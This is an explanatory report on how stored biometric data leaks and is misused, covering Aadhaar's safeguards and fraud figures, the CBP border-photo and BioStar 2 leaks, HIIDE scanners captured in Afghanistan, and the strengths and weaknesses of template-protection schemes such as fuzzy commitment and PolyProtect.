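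Outsiders have had little opportunity to test the claim. CAG's auditors asked for UIDAI's files on information security and the audit reports on its partners, could not get them, and declined to give any assurance on those subjects. They credited UIDAI with holding an internationally recognised security certificate and fining enrolment partners for poor work, but found that UIDAI had no policy for archiving data and removing what it no longer needed.

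CAG was most critical of how UIDAI supervised its partners. The rules require every organisation that requests checks to have its systems audited each year. Certified auditors examined 2 of the 223 organisations in 2015–16 and 106 of 204 in 2018–19. UIDAI may also inspect partners itself, and it inspected eight in 2018–19. It had not verified partners' equipment and technical support before admitting them, although its regulations required it to.

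The auditors' finding about old scanners is the most relevant to fingerprint theft. Until April 2018, partners could use scanners that passed the unencrypted fingerprint to an app, which then encrypted it. A dishonest or badly written app could keep a copy. In February 2017, UIDAI ordered partners to ensure their apps could not store fingerprints and to submit audit reports by the end of March. CAG learned that no reports had arrived by the deadline. Over the next 12 months, UIDAI processed nearly 3.85 billion checks of the type that also gives partners the customer's personal details, and it had no way to confirm that the apps had not kept fingerprints.

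The CAG did not report finding any hidden collection of prints. Finding one would not contradict the government's claim about the central store.

UIDAI agreed to the auditors' recommendations in October 2020. By March 2026 the government was describing three layers of partner audits and a ban on partners keeping biometric data, but it did not say how many partners had completed or passed the audits.

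### Changing what counts as proof

UIDAI cannot replace a copied fingerprint, so it has added conditions for accepting a match. A copied print still matches, but the request must also come from an approved scanner, the finger must appear to be alive and the owner must not have blocked the check.

**Registered scanners** stop apps from collecting customers' fingerprints and replaying them later. Since April 2018, UIDAI has accepted biometric checks only from certified devices that capture, sign and encrypt the print internally. The signature identifies the device that produced the reading, and the device must prevent other programs from feeding it a saved print or extracting its signing key. However, the scanner can still read a silicone finger and will sign and encrypt the result.

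Liveness detection is meant to catch fake fingerprints, such as those made of silicone. By July 2023 UIDAI had introduced software that checks both the fingerprint image and its minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, for signs of a fake. The government's reply to parliament gave no error rates, so it is hard to say how many fakes the software catches or how many real fingers it rejects.

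**The biometric lock** lets Aadhaar holders have UIDAI refuse biometric checks on them until they unlock their biometrics. This is the nearest thing Aadhaar has to revocation, because it makes a copied fingerprint useless within the system even though the holder can't change their fingerprint. The protection ends whenever the lock is open, and people who collect food or cash by fingerprint have to open it regularly.

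A virtual ID is a temporary 16-digit number that an Aadhaar holder can give out in place of their permanent number, then cancel and replace. It protects the permanent number but not the holder's fingerprints. If a partner leaks its customer list, customers who gave it virtual IDs can revoke them. Virtual IDs come too late to protect people whose permanent number is already on a public deed.

**Reference keys** limit what a thief finds in a partner's systems. Since July 2017, UIDAI has required organisations that store Aadhaar numbers to keep them in a separate, secured database called an Aadhaar Data Vault. Their other systems hold an arbitrary reference key for each person, which is useless without access to the vault. CAG found that UIDAI enforced the rule weakly. UIDAI had not specified an encryption method or key strength for the vaults, and it relied on audit reports that partners submitted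 themselves.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has tightened the rules for the people who operate the scanners. RBI's *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, cites reports of fraud through stolen identities and compromised credentials, and requires banks to vet the agents who handle AePS transactions. Careful vetting would make the method that Haryana's police described harder to use, since those fraudsters got their accounts with forged documents.

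None of these measures makes it harder for someone with a stolen collection to search it privately. They also leave the stored template unchanged, unlike the cryptographic methods known as template protection.

Stricter conditions also shut out some honest people. Manual work and age can wear fingerprints down, and in 2018–19 residents paid for about 22 million updates to biometric records that had stopped working or had been poor from the start. The CAG noted that UIDAI had no system for analysing why checks failed. The Supreme Court has ruled that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a check fails. Every welfare office therefore needs another way to verify identity, which fraudsters can also try to exploit.

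### Has fraud fallen?

Few people seem to use the lock. UIDAI launched a new Aadhaar app on 28 January 2026, and its *1 million people update mobile number via Aadhaar App* said soon afterwards that 357,000 holders had used the app to lock or unlock their biometrics. By 18 July, people had downloaded the app 40 million times and used the lock 19.1 million times, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar App Crosses 40 Million Downloads, Driving Convenient Digital Identity Services* (2026). Even if each use came from a different person, that would be about 1.4% of Aadhaar holders. The real share for the app must be smaller, because someone who locks and unlocks once is counted twice. Some people may also have set a lock by older means. The poorer customers who rely on AePS are probably among the least likely to have a smartphone to run the app on.

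The fraud figures are harder to interpret because each official body counts something different. The central bank's ombudsman received 293 complaints about AePS between 12 November 2021 and the end of March 2022, then 1,829 in the following year. The daily rate increased by a factor of about 2.4. For 2023, India's cybercrime centre attributed 11% of online financial fraud to AePS. Biometric Update's *India's Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases* reports that the centre received 1.3 million complaints of such fraud that year. If the 11% applies to all of them, AePS accounted for over 140,000 complaints, and the ombudsman's figures cover only a tiny part of the problem.

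TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) reproduces the most recent figures, from a reply to parliament of 3 August 2026. Banks reported 366 AePS and other Aadhaar-related frauds in the year to March 2025 and 3,319 in the year after. Losses rose from 3.2 million rupees to 21.9 million, or about 6,600 rupees per case in the later year. The ninefold increase in reported cases does not establish a ninefold increase in fraud, because the earlier figure may cover only the months after July 2024, when the central bank told banks to report only cases they concluded were frauds against the bank itself. Under the same rule, reported digital payment frauds of every kind fell from 144,855 to 5,997.

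The table in that reply shows that Aadhaar-related fraud continued after liveness detection arrived in 2023, and that it made up more than half of the cases banks reported in 2025–26. The table has no separate row for AePS before 2024–25, so it cannot show whether fraud fell after the 2023 change.

Some criminals now target the phone number attached to the Aadhaar record. UIDAI accepts one-time codes as well as biometrics, so a thief who gets the codes can pass a check without a fingerprint, even if the victim has locked their biometrics. In July 2026 Delhi police arrested a man over loans worth about 16 million rupees taken out in the names of nearly 50 people. The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026) reports that, according to police, his associates had first changed the victims' registered phone numbers.

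Face checks are becoming more important too. In September 2026 UIDAI released software that lets other organisations build its face check into their own apps, according to *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox* (Macdonald, 2026). The face check has its own liveness test, but police in Ahmedabad arrested four people in 2026 for allegedly using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) and illegal access to Aadhaar-linked systems. Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026) says they were also changing victims' registered phone numbers, which they used to open bank accounts and apply for loans.

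## Copies outside the main database: border photographs, door locks and Afghan field devices

Nobody has shown that thieves got into Aadhaar's central database, but fraudsters found enrolled people's fingerprints on land deeds. Copies outside the main database also build up when organisations test equipment, rent software or issue portable scanners. In 2019 a hacker stole US border photographs from a camera company that was not supposed to have them, and researchers found a door-lock supplier's fingerprint database open to the internet. In 2021 the Taliban captured scanners holding records of Afghans who had worked for the United States.

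### Border photographs on a USB drive

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began a pilot at the Anzalduas border crossing in Texas to test whether cameras could photograph people in moving cars well enough for face recognition. CBP hired Unisys to build the system, and Unisys hired a smaller company, Perceptics, to supply the cameras. CBP used the photographs only for testing, not to check anyone's identity.

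*Review of CBP’s Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the DHS inspector general, describes how the photographs got out. They were on a computer connected to the cameras at the crossing. At least three times between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics asked for access to do maintenance, such as replacing lenses, and CBP and Unisys approved the work. While on site, Perceptics staff plugged in an unencrypted USB hard drive and copied the photographs. They took the drive to the company's office in Tennessee and uploaded the files to a server. Unisys's investigation found that the Perceptics staff wanted the images to improve performance.

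Some time before 13 May 2019, a hacker calling himself Boris Bullet Dodger attacked Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin within 72 hours. Perceptics did not pay, and the hacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. CBP estimated that the network had held about 184,000 photographs of travellers, or 100,000 without duplicates, but the inspector general could not independently confirm how many Perceptics had copied. CBP found 19 of the photographs among the published files, though the hacker may have kept many more.

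CBP's privacy office rated the risk to travellers as low. The photographs had no names or other personal details attached, so they lacked the link between body and name that makes the OPM files useful. The inspector general was less reassured, because better face recognition could let someone learn more about the people photographed.

Perceptics also had about 105,000 licence plate images from earlier work. CBP had allowed it to take these and keep them for a year, but Perceptics kept them longer. CNN (2020) found at least 50,000 American plate numbers among the published data. Enforcing the one-year limit would have protected the plates. By contrast, Perceptics never had permission to copy the travellers' photographs.

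CBP had plenty of rules against the copying. DHS banned staff and contractors from putting sensitive data on unapproved drives. Perceptics employees had completed their privacy training and signed rules of behaviour, and Perceptics' contract included the same security clauses as CBP's contract with Unisys. CBP had also produced 56 privacy documents for the wider programme. But the computer at the crossing had an open USB port and held unencrypted photographs. CBP disabled the USB ports after the breach. Doing so earlier would have stopped the copying, whatever the technicians intended. Deleting photographs from that computer once they had reached CBP's database would also have left fewer to copy at each visit.

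CBP denied that it had failed to protect the data. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) quotes CBP's chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, who blamed a subcontractor that had "disregarded the terms of their contract". Perceptics' chief executive, John Dalton, had written in HSToday, a homeland security news site, that the company acted "within the scope of our contracts". The inspector general did not interview either contractor, but the work orders support Moak's account, since none authorised anyone to download images. CBP was still responsible for securing the equipment, even though a subcontractor had supplied it.

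CBP did not know that Perceptics' copy existed. It learned of the theft from a news article on 24 May 2019, about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys, although the contract required a report within an hour. CBP then looked for other copies by inspecting equipment at four airports and a test facility. Closer examinations at three of these sites found no travellers' biometrics on the devices. CBP made Unisys end its contract with Perceptics and suspended Perceptics from federal contracts, but lifted the suspension about three months later.

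### A door-lock database open to the internet

BioStar 2 is software from the South Korean company Suprema that businesses use to control who can open which doors, by fingerprint or face. On 5 August 2019 Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, researchers working with the privacy software review site vpnMentor, found one of BioStar 2's databases while scanning the internet for badly protected systems. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) reports that they got in through an ordinary web browser and extracted data by changing the search terms in the web address. They contacted Suprema on 7 August, and it closed the database on 13 August. By vpnMentor's account, someone at Suprema's German office hung up on them, and the French office was more helpful.

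The researchers could access 27.8 million records, including logs of who had entered and left secure areas, so the total is not a count of people. The database also held fingerprints, photographs, home addresses, security clearances and unencrypted passwords. vpnMentor advised BioStar 2's customers to change their passwords immediately. It could offer no similar remedy for the fingerprints, and suggested only that people tell their employer they were worried.

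vpnMentor warned that an intruder with an administrator's account could replace an employee's stored fingerprint with their own and then open the door without needing a fake finger. A business that notices the change can undo it by correcting the record.

vpnMentor put the number of fingerprint records at more than a million. Rotem told BBC News' *Biostar 2* how the researchers reached this figure. They thought it would be unethical to download everything, so they took hundreds of samples, which appeared to contain fingerprint patterns from a random selection of accounts. They used Suprema's own software to turn about half a dozen into visible prints, and estimated the total from there. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London who was not involved, thought it reasonable to assume that the remaining files were similar, and said the regulator should work out the scale.

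The sampling is good evidence that the database contained fingerprint data, but weaker evidence of how many people it covered. The fingerprint figures vpnMentor gave for individual customers, which it presented as examples, add up to only about 131,000 users or prints, most of them from a chain of gyms in India and Sri Lanka. Its suggestion that the leak could affect tens of millions of people is much harder to support. It relied on BioStar 2's 1.5 million installations worldwide, but Suprema said the incident involved only a limited number of customers who used a particular cloud service. London's Metropolitan Police, which reportedly used Suprema's technology, said none of its biometric systems had been exposed.

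Suprema also disputed what kind of data the researchers had found. vpnMentor wrote that the company stored people's "actual fingerprints". Suprema replied that the files contained templates from which nobody could reconstruct "a complete image" (Ingersoll, 2019, *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*). These descriptions may differ less than they seem to, if Suprema's software can draw a recognisable pattern from a template without recovering the whole print. Even then, it is unclear whether a fake finger made from such a pattern would open a door. vpnMentor proposed scrambling each print like a password, but ordinary password scrambling would not work because readings of the same finger vary.

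Belgium's data protection authority took the leak more seriously than Suprema did. The employment agency Adecco told the authority that the breach had compromised the biometric data of about 2,000 Belgian employees, according to Bloomberg. The law firm Hunton reports that the authority's commissioner, David Stevens, reminded organisations to ask whether they need biometrics or could use something less intrusive.

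### Was anything stolen?

The BioStar 2 database was exposed, but nobody has shown that a criminal copied it. Suprema said it had no sign that anyone had downloaded the data, and that an outside forensics firm had confirmed there was no further access. Its claim about downloads can only refer to large-scale copying, since the researchers themselves had taken hundreds of samples. The Brussels Times' *The digital fingerprints of 2,000 Belgians temporarily published*, citing vpnMentor, also reports that Suprema seemed to have fixed the fault before anyone could steal anything.

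Rotem doubted the forensics firm's finding. He told the technology news site Verdict that Suprema had never asked which internet addresses the researchers had used, so it could not tell their visits from anyone else's. He accepted that server logs could show how many addresses had connected, when, and what they did. The finding therefore depends on the logs, which would have to cover the whole time the database was open. It is unclear when that period began.

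Adecco's employees cannot change their fingerprints just in case, so they depend on their employer's supplier to have kept good logs.

Requiring a login would have prevented the exposure. Limiting copies could also have reduced the damage, because a door lock can check a fingerprint against a template stored in the lock or on the employee's card, without a copy in the supplier's cloud. Ten days after closing the database, Suprema still did not know how many customers were affected.

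Backups create more copies, which a custodian can easily forget when deleting someone's record. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Suprema's BioStar*, a more recent notice from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let anyone with network access download BioStar's backup files without logging in. INCIBE warned that the files could help an attacker get into databases.

### What the Taliban captured

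During the war in Afghanistan, US troops used portable scanners to record people's fingerprints, irises and faces and compare them with watchlists. One of the main scanners was the Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE). By 2011 the US military had about 4.8 million biometric records of people in Afghanistan and Iraq, about 630,000 of them collected with HIIDE devices, according to the commentary site Informed Comment (2021). The records covered suspected insurgents and Afghans who worked on American bases and projects.

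The Intercept (2021) first reported that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices during their advance that August, citing one current and three former members of the US military. It was unclear how much of the wider database this compromised. One former special operations soldier thought the Taliban lacked the equipment to use the data but could get help from Pakistan's intelligence service.

The devices were dangerous even without a connection to the central database. Two US military officers told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. Newer models relied more on the network but still kept the profiles of people employed on American projects nearby. Soldiers needed the local copy because a remote checkpoint might have no connection, but anyone who captured a device also got a list of the Afghans in the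 area who had helped the Americans.

The officers said the military was still using HIIDE devices in 2021, but the Pentagon's inspector general says they were retired in 2015. The officers may have been using the name for later models, or some old devices may have stayed in use. Either way, retiring a scanner does not erase the data stored on it.

The Taliban also took over the buildings and staff of the Afghan government, which had several biometric databases of its own. Human Rights Watch examined six systems in *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* but got no substantive answers about them from the US government or the other funders. The table shows what it could establish by March 2022.

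| System | People in it | Evidence of Taliban access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US military database | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Some records, through captured devices |
| National identity cards | Afghans who registered for an electronic card | A Taliban commander claimed to be using national biometric systems |
| Afghan police and army biometric database | Soldiers, police officers and criminal suspects | Unknown |
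| Army and police payroll | Soldiers and police officers, with details of their relatives | Conflicting accounts |
| Intelligence service payroll | Intelligence staff | A former official said the Taliban had seized equipment; unverified |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Judges were convinced of it; unproven |

The custodian of the army and police payroll database may have secured it in time. The database held around half a million records, with no data deleted since each person enlisted, according to Biometric Update. An unnamed former official said the Taliban had access to it. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that people who worked with the system believed the US government had removed the servers from the country. If the adviser is right, it was easier to rescue a central database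 than to collect scanners scattered across a war zone.

Encryption alone might not have protected the databases that stayed behind, because the Taliban could threaten the people who knew the passwords. The Taliban detained two senior employees of a company to make it keep maintaining one of the systems, according to a person familiar with that system. The company refused. A court administrator said the Taliban had ordered him to hand over his password to a database of criminal cases. Deleting the records or taking away the only copy would have kept the data from the Taliban even if they used force.

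### Evidence of reprisals

The clearest evidence that the Taliban used biometric equipment after taking power comes from a former military commander. He told Human Rights Watch that Taliban forces detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE, a device he knew from his own training. They said they would kill him if the scan confirmed he had been in the military. The scan found no match, and they eventually released him.

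His account is good evidence that the Taliban had a working scanner and wanted to use it to find former soldiers. It also suggests that the records they searched were incomplete, since the scan missed a real commander.

The evidence that a biometric record led the Taliban to someone is weaker. Members of an online group for judges said Taliban officials had arrested a judge at a passport office in Bamiyan after his fingerprints helped to identify him. Another judge said Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's home, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. The first account is second-hand, and in the second a neighbour or colleague could have given the Taliban the address. The commander also saw fighters at checkpoints comparing people with lists of names and photographs, which requires no biometric matching.

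Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in reprisals between 15 August and 31 October 2021, but did not trace those cases to biometric records. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. The fear had precedents, however. In 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that Taliban fighters had used scanners to identify members of the security forces among bus passengers and then executed them.

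Some Afghans had protected themselves by giving the government less information. Five of the six judges that Human Rights Watch interviewed had not disclosed their profession when they registered for an identity card, and a former deputy commander had registered as a farmer. This continued to protect them in that database after the government fell, but the Supreme Court's payroll still listed its judges.

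Warning the victims was also harder than it had been for OPM, which could write to people without endangering them. A letter about a US military database could identify its recipient as someone who had worked for the Americans. Human Rights Watch asked the governments and companies involved to tell people what had happened to their data, unless a warning would put them at greater risk.

### Scanners for sale

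Anyone could also buy these scanners online. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022) describes how members of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, bought two HIIDEs and four SEEK IIs, a similar model, from an online auction house. All the storage was unencrypted, and a well-documented standard password was enough to get in. One device, last used between Kabul and Kandahar in mid-2012, contained the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people.

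The purchases show that an ordinary buyer could read such a device ten years after its last use, which makes it less likely that the Taliban needed Pakistan's help to read the ones they captured. The purchases are not evidence of what the Taliban found on those devices.

The CCC informed the German army, the US Department of Defense and the manufacturer. The German army acknowledged receipt, the Department of Defense referred the researchers to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer, by the CCC's account, did nothing. Gizmodo reports that the department's press secretary told the *New York Times* that he could not confirm the data was authentic, and gave an address in Virginia for returning the device. Two and a half months after their warning, the researchers ordered another device online. *HIIDE and SEEK* (kantorkel and sn, 2024), a talk about the same research, included an eBay listing,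 viewed on 23 July 2024, apparently for yet another device.

The records the CCC found were on a portable device, and the payroll servers may have escaped capture because they were in one place. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the CCC's conclusion that collecting biometrics centrally in bulk is always a bad idea. But without a programme to record the population, the scanners would have held far fewer people's details. The CCC also quotes a member of the US military who warned in 2007 that a similar database in Iraq "becomes a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands".

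### Counting the devices but not the data

The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) found that the armed forces kept good track of their current biometric scanners. The army, for example, could list 3,930 by serial number, unit and location. But such an inventory doesn't record whose fingerprints are stored on each scanner, or whether anybody erased them before it left the military's possession.

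At least two commands had devices without encryption. The Pentagon had required encryption for sensitive data on mobile devices since 2007, but its biometrics policy did not make clear whether this requirement covered scanners. Military rules required staff to erase or destroy hard drives before disposal, but nobody had to give the disposal agency proof of this. The agency told the inspectors that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to check. A Pentagon official agreed to add encryption, erasure and record-keeping to the policy, and expected to publish the new version by the end of 2024.

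Requiring proof of erasure before disposal might have kept the scanners with stored records off eBay, if they got there through official channels. It would not have helped with scanners that the Taliban captured in the field. Erasing those remotely would have required them to be switched on and connected, and a captor can keep them offline. A safer design would encrypt the records and make the scanner fetch a new key from the network every few days, so that the records on a captured scanner would soon become unreadable without a remote command. But a patrol out of contact for too long would lose its watchlist. The HIIDE could not have worked this way because it had no encryption.

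With thousands of scanners, some losses are almost certain. If each of the army's 3,930 devices had a 0.1% chance of being lost in a year (an illustrative figure), the army would lose about four a year on average, and the chance of losing at least one would be 98%. If each held 2,632 unencrypted records, like the one the CCC bought, about 10,000 records would be lost a year, including duplicates. Deleting nine-tenths of the records on every scanner would cut that to about 1,000, even if the army lost just as many scanners.

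## Storing biometrics so that a stolen record can be replaced

Template protection tries to make a stolen record less useful, whereas deleting most of the records on a scanner leaves the remaining ones just as useful to someone who captures it. The custodian stores a transformed or encrypted template, which should reveal little to a thief. If the template is stolen, the custodian cancels it and makes a different one from the same finger. Researchers have proposed many ways of doing this since the 1990s, only some of which have held up reasonably well. None helps once a thief has the fingerprint image.

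### Why hashing works for passwords but not for fingerprints

Websites scramble stored passwords by hashing them. A hash function turns each password into a fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse, so a thief who copies the hashes still has to guess the passwords.

Hash functions are designed to magnify small differences, so changing one letter of a password produces a completely different hash. Juels and Wattenberg note in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (1999, 2013 copy) that fingerprint readers almost always extract different data from the same finger, even moments apart. The hash of the owner's second reading would therefore be no closer to the stored hash than a stranger's.

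Ordinary encryption protects templates only while they are in storage, because the server has to decrypt them for each comparison.

### What a protected record has to do

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines three properties that a protected record should have:

- Irreversibility means that nobody can use the record to learn anything about the original biometric data.
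- Unlinkability means that nobody can connect two records with each other or with the person they came from.
- Renewability means that the custodian can make many unlinkable records from one person's biometric data, each of which still recognises that person.

Irreversibility guards against fake fingers, and unlinkability guards against tracking people across databases. Renewability lets the owner get a new record after a theft. The standard separately defines revocability as the ability to stop a particular record from verifying anyone again. Any custodian can revoke a record by keeping a list of cancelled ones, but it is harder to issue a replacement that the thief cannot connect with the old record.

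Taken literally, the standard's definition of irreversibility rules out learning any information at all. The ICO paraphrases it as making templates "difficult to reverse engineer", which is closer to what most methods achieve.

### Distorting the fingerprint on purpose

*Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) describes IBM's early work on what became known as cancelable biometrics. The same three researchers explain the method in a patent, *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*, and compare it to replacing a credit card.

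The software distorts every reading in the same secret way before comparing it with the stored record. It might move the points where fingerprint ridges end or split, or warp a photograph of a face. The custodian never stores the undistorted version. After a theft, it picks a new distortion and enrols the person again. A bank and an employer can use different distortions so that their records of the same person do not match. A distorted reading has the same format as an ordinary one, so existing matching software can process it. But the software has to line up each reading in a standard position before distorting it, because otherwise a finger placed slightly to the left would look like a different finger.

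*Performance evaluation of cancelable biometrics* (Ratha, 2010) gives four conditions for a good distortion. Here, D is the distance between two templates, t is the largest distance that counts as a match, and T is the distortion.

1. Different people stay apart: if D(x₁, x₂) > t, then D(T(x₁), T(x₂)) > t.
2. Two readings of one finger stay together: if D(x₁, x₂) < t, then D(T(x₁), T(x₂)) < t.
3. The distorted template does not match the original: D(x, T(x)) > t.
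4. Two distortions of one finger do not match each other: D(T₁(x), T₂(x)) > t.

None of these conditions requires the distortion to be irreversible, and one of Ratha's designs was reversible. It multiplied the template by a secret matrix, so anyone with the matrix could undo the multiplication and recover the template. Ratha fixed this by keeping only the sign of each resulting number, recording a 1 if it was positive and a 0 otherwise. This destroys the information needed to reverse the calculation, but it also makes more inputs produce the same record, so a thief needs fewer guesses to find one that works.

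Ratha's accuracy results show how much these systems can depend on keeping the distortion secret. His basic fingerprint matcher accepted the right person only 62% of the time when he set it to accept one impostor in 10,000. When he gave each person a different distortion, it accepted every genuine user and no impostors. Ratha attributes the perfect score partly to the secret distortions, and says accuracy would be no better than before if everyone shared one. A thief who steals someone's distortion along with their record therefore has to get past only the basic matcher.

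### Hiding a key behind a fingerprint

Juels and Wattenberg's method, fuzzy commitment, lets the custodian use a hash even though readings of the same fingerprint differ. The custodian hashes a random key instead of the fingerprint and uses the fingerprint to hide the key. An error-correcting code, like the kind that lets a scratched CD play, then corrects for the differences.

A ten-bit example shows each step. It uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

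At enrolment, the custodian picks a random key, 10, and repeats each bit five times to get the codeword 11111 00000. The person's template is 10110 01101. XORing the codeword with the template gives the helper data, 01001 01101, which will later allow a slightly different reading to reproduce the key. The custodian stores the helper data and a hash of the codeword, and deletes the key, the codeword and the template.

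At the next visit, the scanner reads 10010 01001, which differs from the template in two places. The XOR of this reading and the helper data is 11011 00100, which is the original codeword with errors in the same two places. A majority vote in each block of five gives 1 and 0, so the key is 10 again. The custodian rebuilds the codeword and hashes it, and the result matches the stored hash.

To replace a stolen record, the custodian picks a new key, such as 01, and repeats the procedure with the same finger.

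| | Original record | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key | 10 | 01 |
| Codeword | 11111 00000 | 00000 11111 |
| Template | 10110 01101 | 10110 01101 |
| Helper data | 01001 01101 | 10110 10010 |
| New reading | 10010 01001 | 10010 01001 |
| Reading XOR helper data | 11011 00100 | 00100 11011 |
| Key after majority vote | 10 | 01 |

A stranger whose finger reads 01100 11010 gets 00101 10111 from the original record. The vote turns this into the key 01, whose hash does not match, so the system rejects the stranger.

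With only four possible keys, a thief could hash all four codewords, find the one that matches the stored hash, and XOR that codeword with the helper data to get the exact template. Real systems need far more possible keys. Juels and Wattenberg recommend keys of about 80 bits, which would take a thief an average of 2⁷⁹ attempts to guess. They also found a suitable code for the fingerprint chips of the time. It uses 511-bit codewords, carries a 76-bit key and corrects up to 85 wrong bits, or almost 17% of the codeword.

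Those figures assume that every bit of the template is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Juels and Wattenberg acknowledged both this assumption and the fact that many fingerprint templates were not strings of bits.

### What the helper data gives away

In *Fuzzy Extractors* (2008; preliminary version 2004), Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues worked out what happens when the template is partly predictable. A fuzzy extractor consists of two procedures. The first takes a reading and produces a key and some helper data. The second takes a later reading and the helper data, and produces the same key if the two readings are close enough. The key has to look random even to someone who has the helper data.

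They measure unpredictability as entropy. A template has m bits of entropy if the best single guess at it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Suppose the custodian makes n bits of helper data from a code that carries k bits. Dodis and colleagues proved that someone who sees the helper data still faces, on average, at least

m − (n − k)

bits of entropy. The helper data can therefore cost up to n − k bits.

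In the ten-bit example, n − k is 10 − 2 = 8. A completely random template has 10 bits of entropy, so 2 bits remain, which correspond to the four possible keys. For the fingerprint code, n − k is 511 − 76 = 435. A completely random 511-bit template would retain 76 bits, but the theorem guarantees no security for one with 400 bits of entropy, although a thief might still be unable to recover it. Turning the remaining entropy into an almost perfectly random key can remove up to 158 more bits at the security level that Dodis and colleagues suggest.

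Fingerprints are much more predictable than random bits, since neighbouring ridges tend to run in the same direction. Noise adds to the problem, because a code that corrects more errors carries fewer key bits and so loses more entropy. This kind of protection therefore works poorly for features that are both noisy and easy to guess.

The system's false match rate limits how well a fuzzy commitment protects a stolen record. A thief can privately try other people's fingerprints against the record as often as they like. If the system accepts one impostor in 10,000, the most that NIST allows, the thief will need about 10,000 strangers' prints on average to open a record. That makes the record only about as hard to break as a four-digit PIN, however long its key. Opening it reveals the codeword, which together with the helper data gives the thief the exact template. A custodian can make the record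 harder to break by combining several fingers, or by adding a password or a secret stored elsewhere.

Splitting the template into blocks, as in the ten-bit example, can make the thief's job even easier. *Statistical attack against fuzzy commitment scheme* tested iris systems that bind a separate codeword to each part of the template. A stranger's iris is much more likely to match one part by chance than the whole, so the researchers could attack each part separately. They recovered keys with what they called "alarming low effort".

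### Linking two records of one person

The replacement in the table fails ISO's unlinkability requirement. The XOR of the two pieces of helper data, 01001 01101 and 10110 10010, cancels out the template and leaves 11111 11111, which is a codeword. Two unrelated people with random templates would produce a codeword only once in 256 times, and practically never with the 511-bit code. A thief who steals an employer's database and a gym's can therefore search for records of the same person by looking for pairs whose XOR is a codeword, or close to one if the two organisations took separate readings.

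Dodis and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider attackers who see several pieces of helper data from related readings. Revocation creates this situation, because the thief has the old record and may later steal the new one. In the example, the second record reveals that the two belong to one person but adds nothing about the template, though other designs leak more.

Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, tested a scheme that hides a face template of 180 numbers behind a different random matrix in each record. Each record gives a thief 120 equations about the template, which is too few to solve for it, but two records give 240, which is more than enough. The researchers made two records from each of 1,000 photographs and recovered every template exactly. A custodian who renews everyone's record from stored samples also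 makes two records from the same sample.

Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, looked for a method that aid organisations could use on cheap phones. The researchers, some of whom work for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cite the scanners left in Afghanistan as an example of the danger. They assumed that anyone who steals a phone gets everything on it, including any secrets.

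They chose PolyProtect, a kind of deliberate distortion. It takes seven numbers at a time from a face template of 512 numbers, raises each to a secret power, multiplies each result by a secret whole number and adds them up. Neighbouring groups of seven can overlap. More overlap keeps more information, which improves the matching but also gives a thief more equations to use. The table shows the results on photographs from a field project in Ethiopia with 942 participants, half of whom the researchers set aside for testing.

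| Numbers shared by neighbouring groups | Right person accepted | Templates recovered (strict matching) | Templates recovered (looser matching) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 94.27% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 0 | 93.40% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 95.65% | 0% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 95.97% | 0.83% | 34.59% |
| 6 | 96.39% | 98.20% | 98.20% |

Strict matching here means accepting one impostor in 10,000, and looser matching means accepting one in 1,000. Raising the overlap from four to six increases acceptance by less than one percentage point, but the attack goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. As with Ratha's matcher, the gain in accuracy over an unprotected system depends on keeping the numbers secret. When an impostor used the victim's stolen numbers, accuracy fell below that of the unprotected system in almost every test.

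PolyProtect records were hard to link by comparing them directly. On a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable), unprotected face templates scored 0.757 and protected ones about 0.08. But the chance of recovering the original rose as the researchers combined more records of the same template. With no overlap, one record gives 74 equations for 512 unknowns, so seven records give more equations than unknowns. A custodian that uses PolyProtect can replace a stolen record, but perhaps not many times. A follow-up, *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026), looks for ways to make the templates harder to invert.

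### Turning a template back into a face

Prabhakar and colleagues cite attacks on unprotected face templates in which over 90% of the reconstructed faces passed the system's check. Suprema defended itself after the BioStar 2 leak by saying that nobody could reconstruct a complete fingerprint image from its templates, but this kind of reassurance is out of date, at least for faces.

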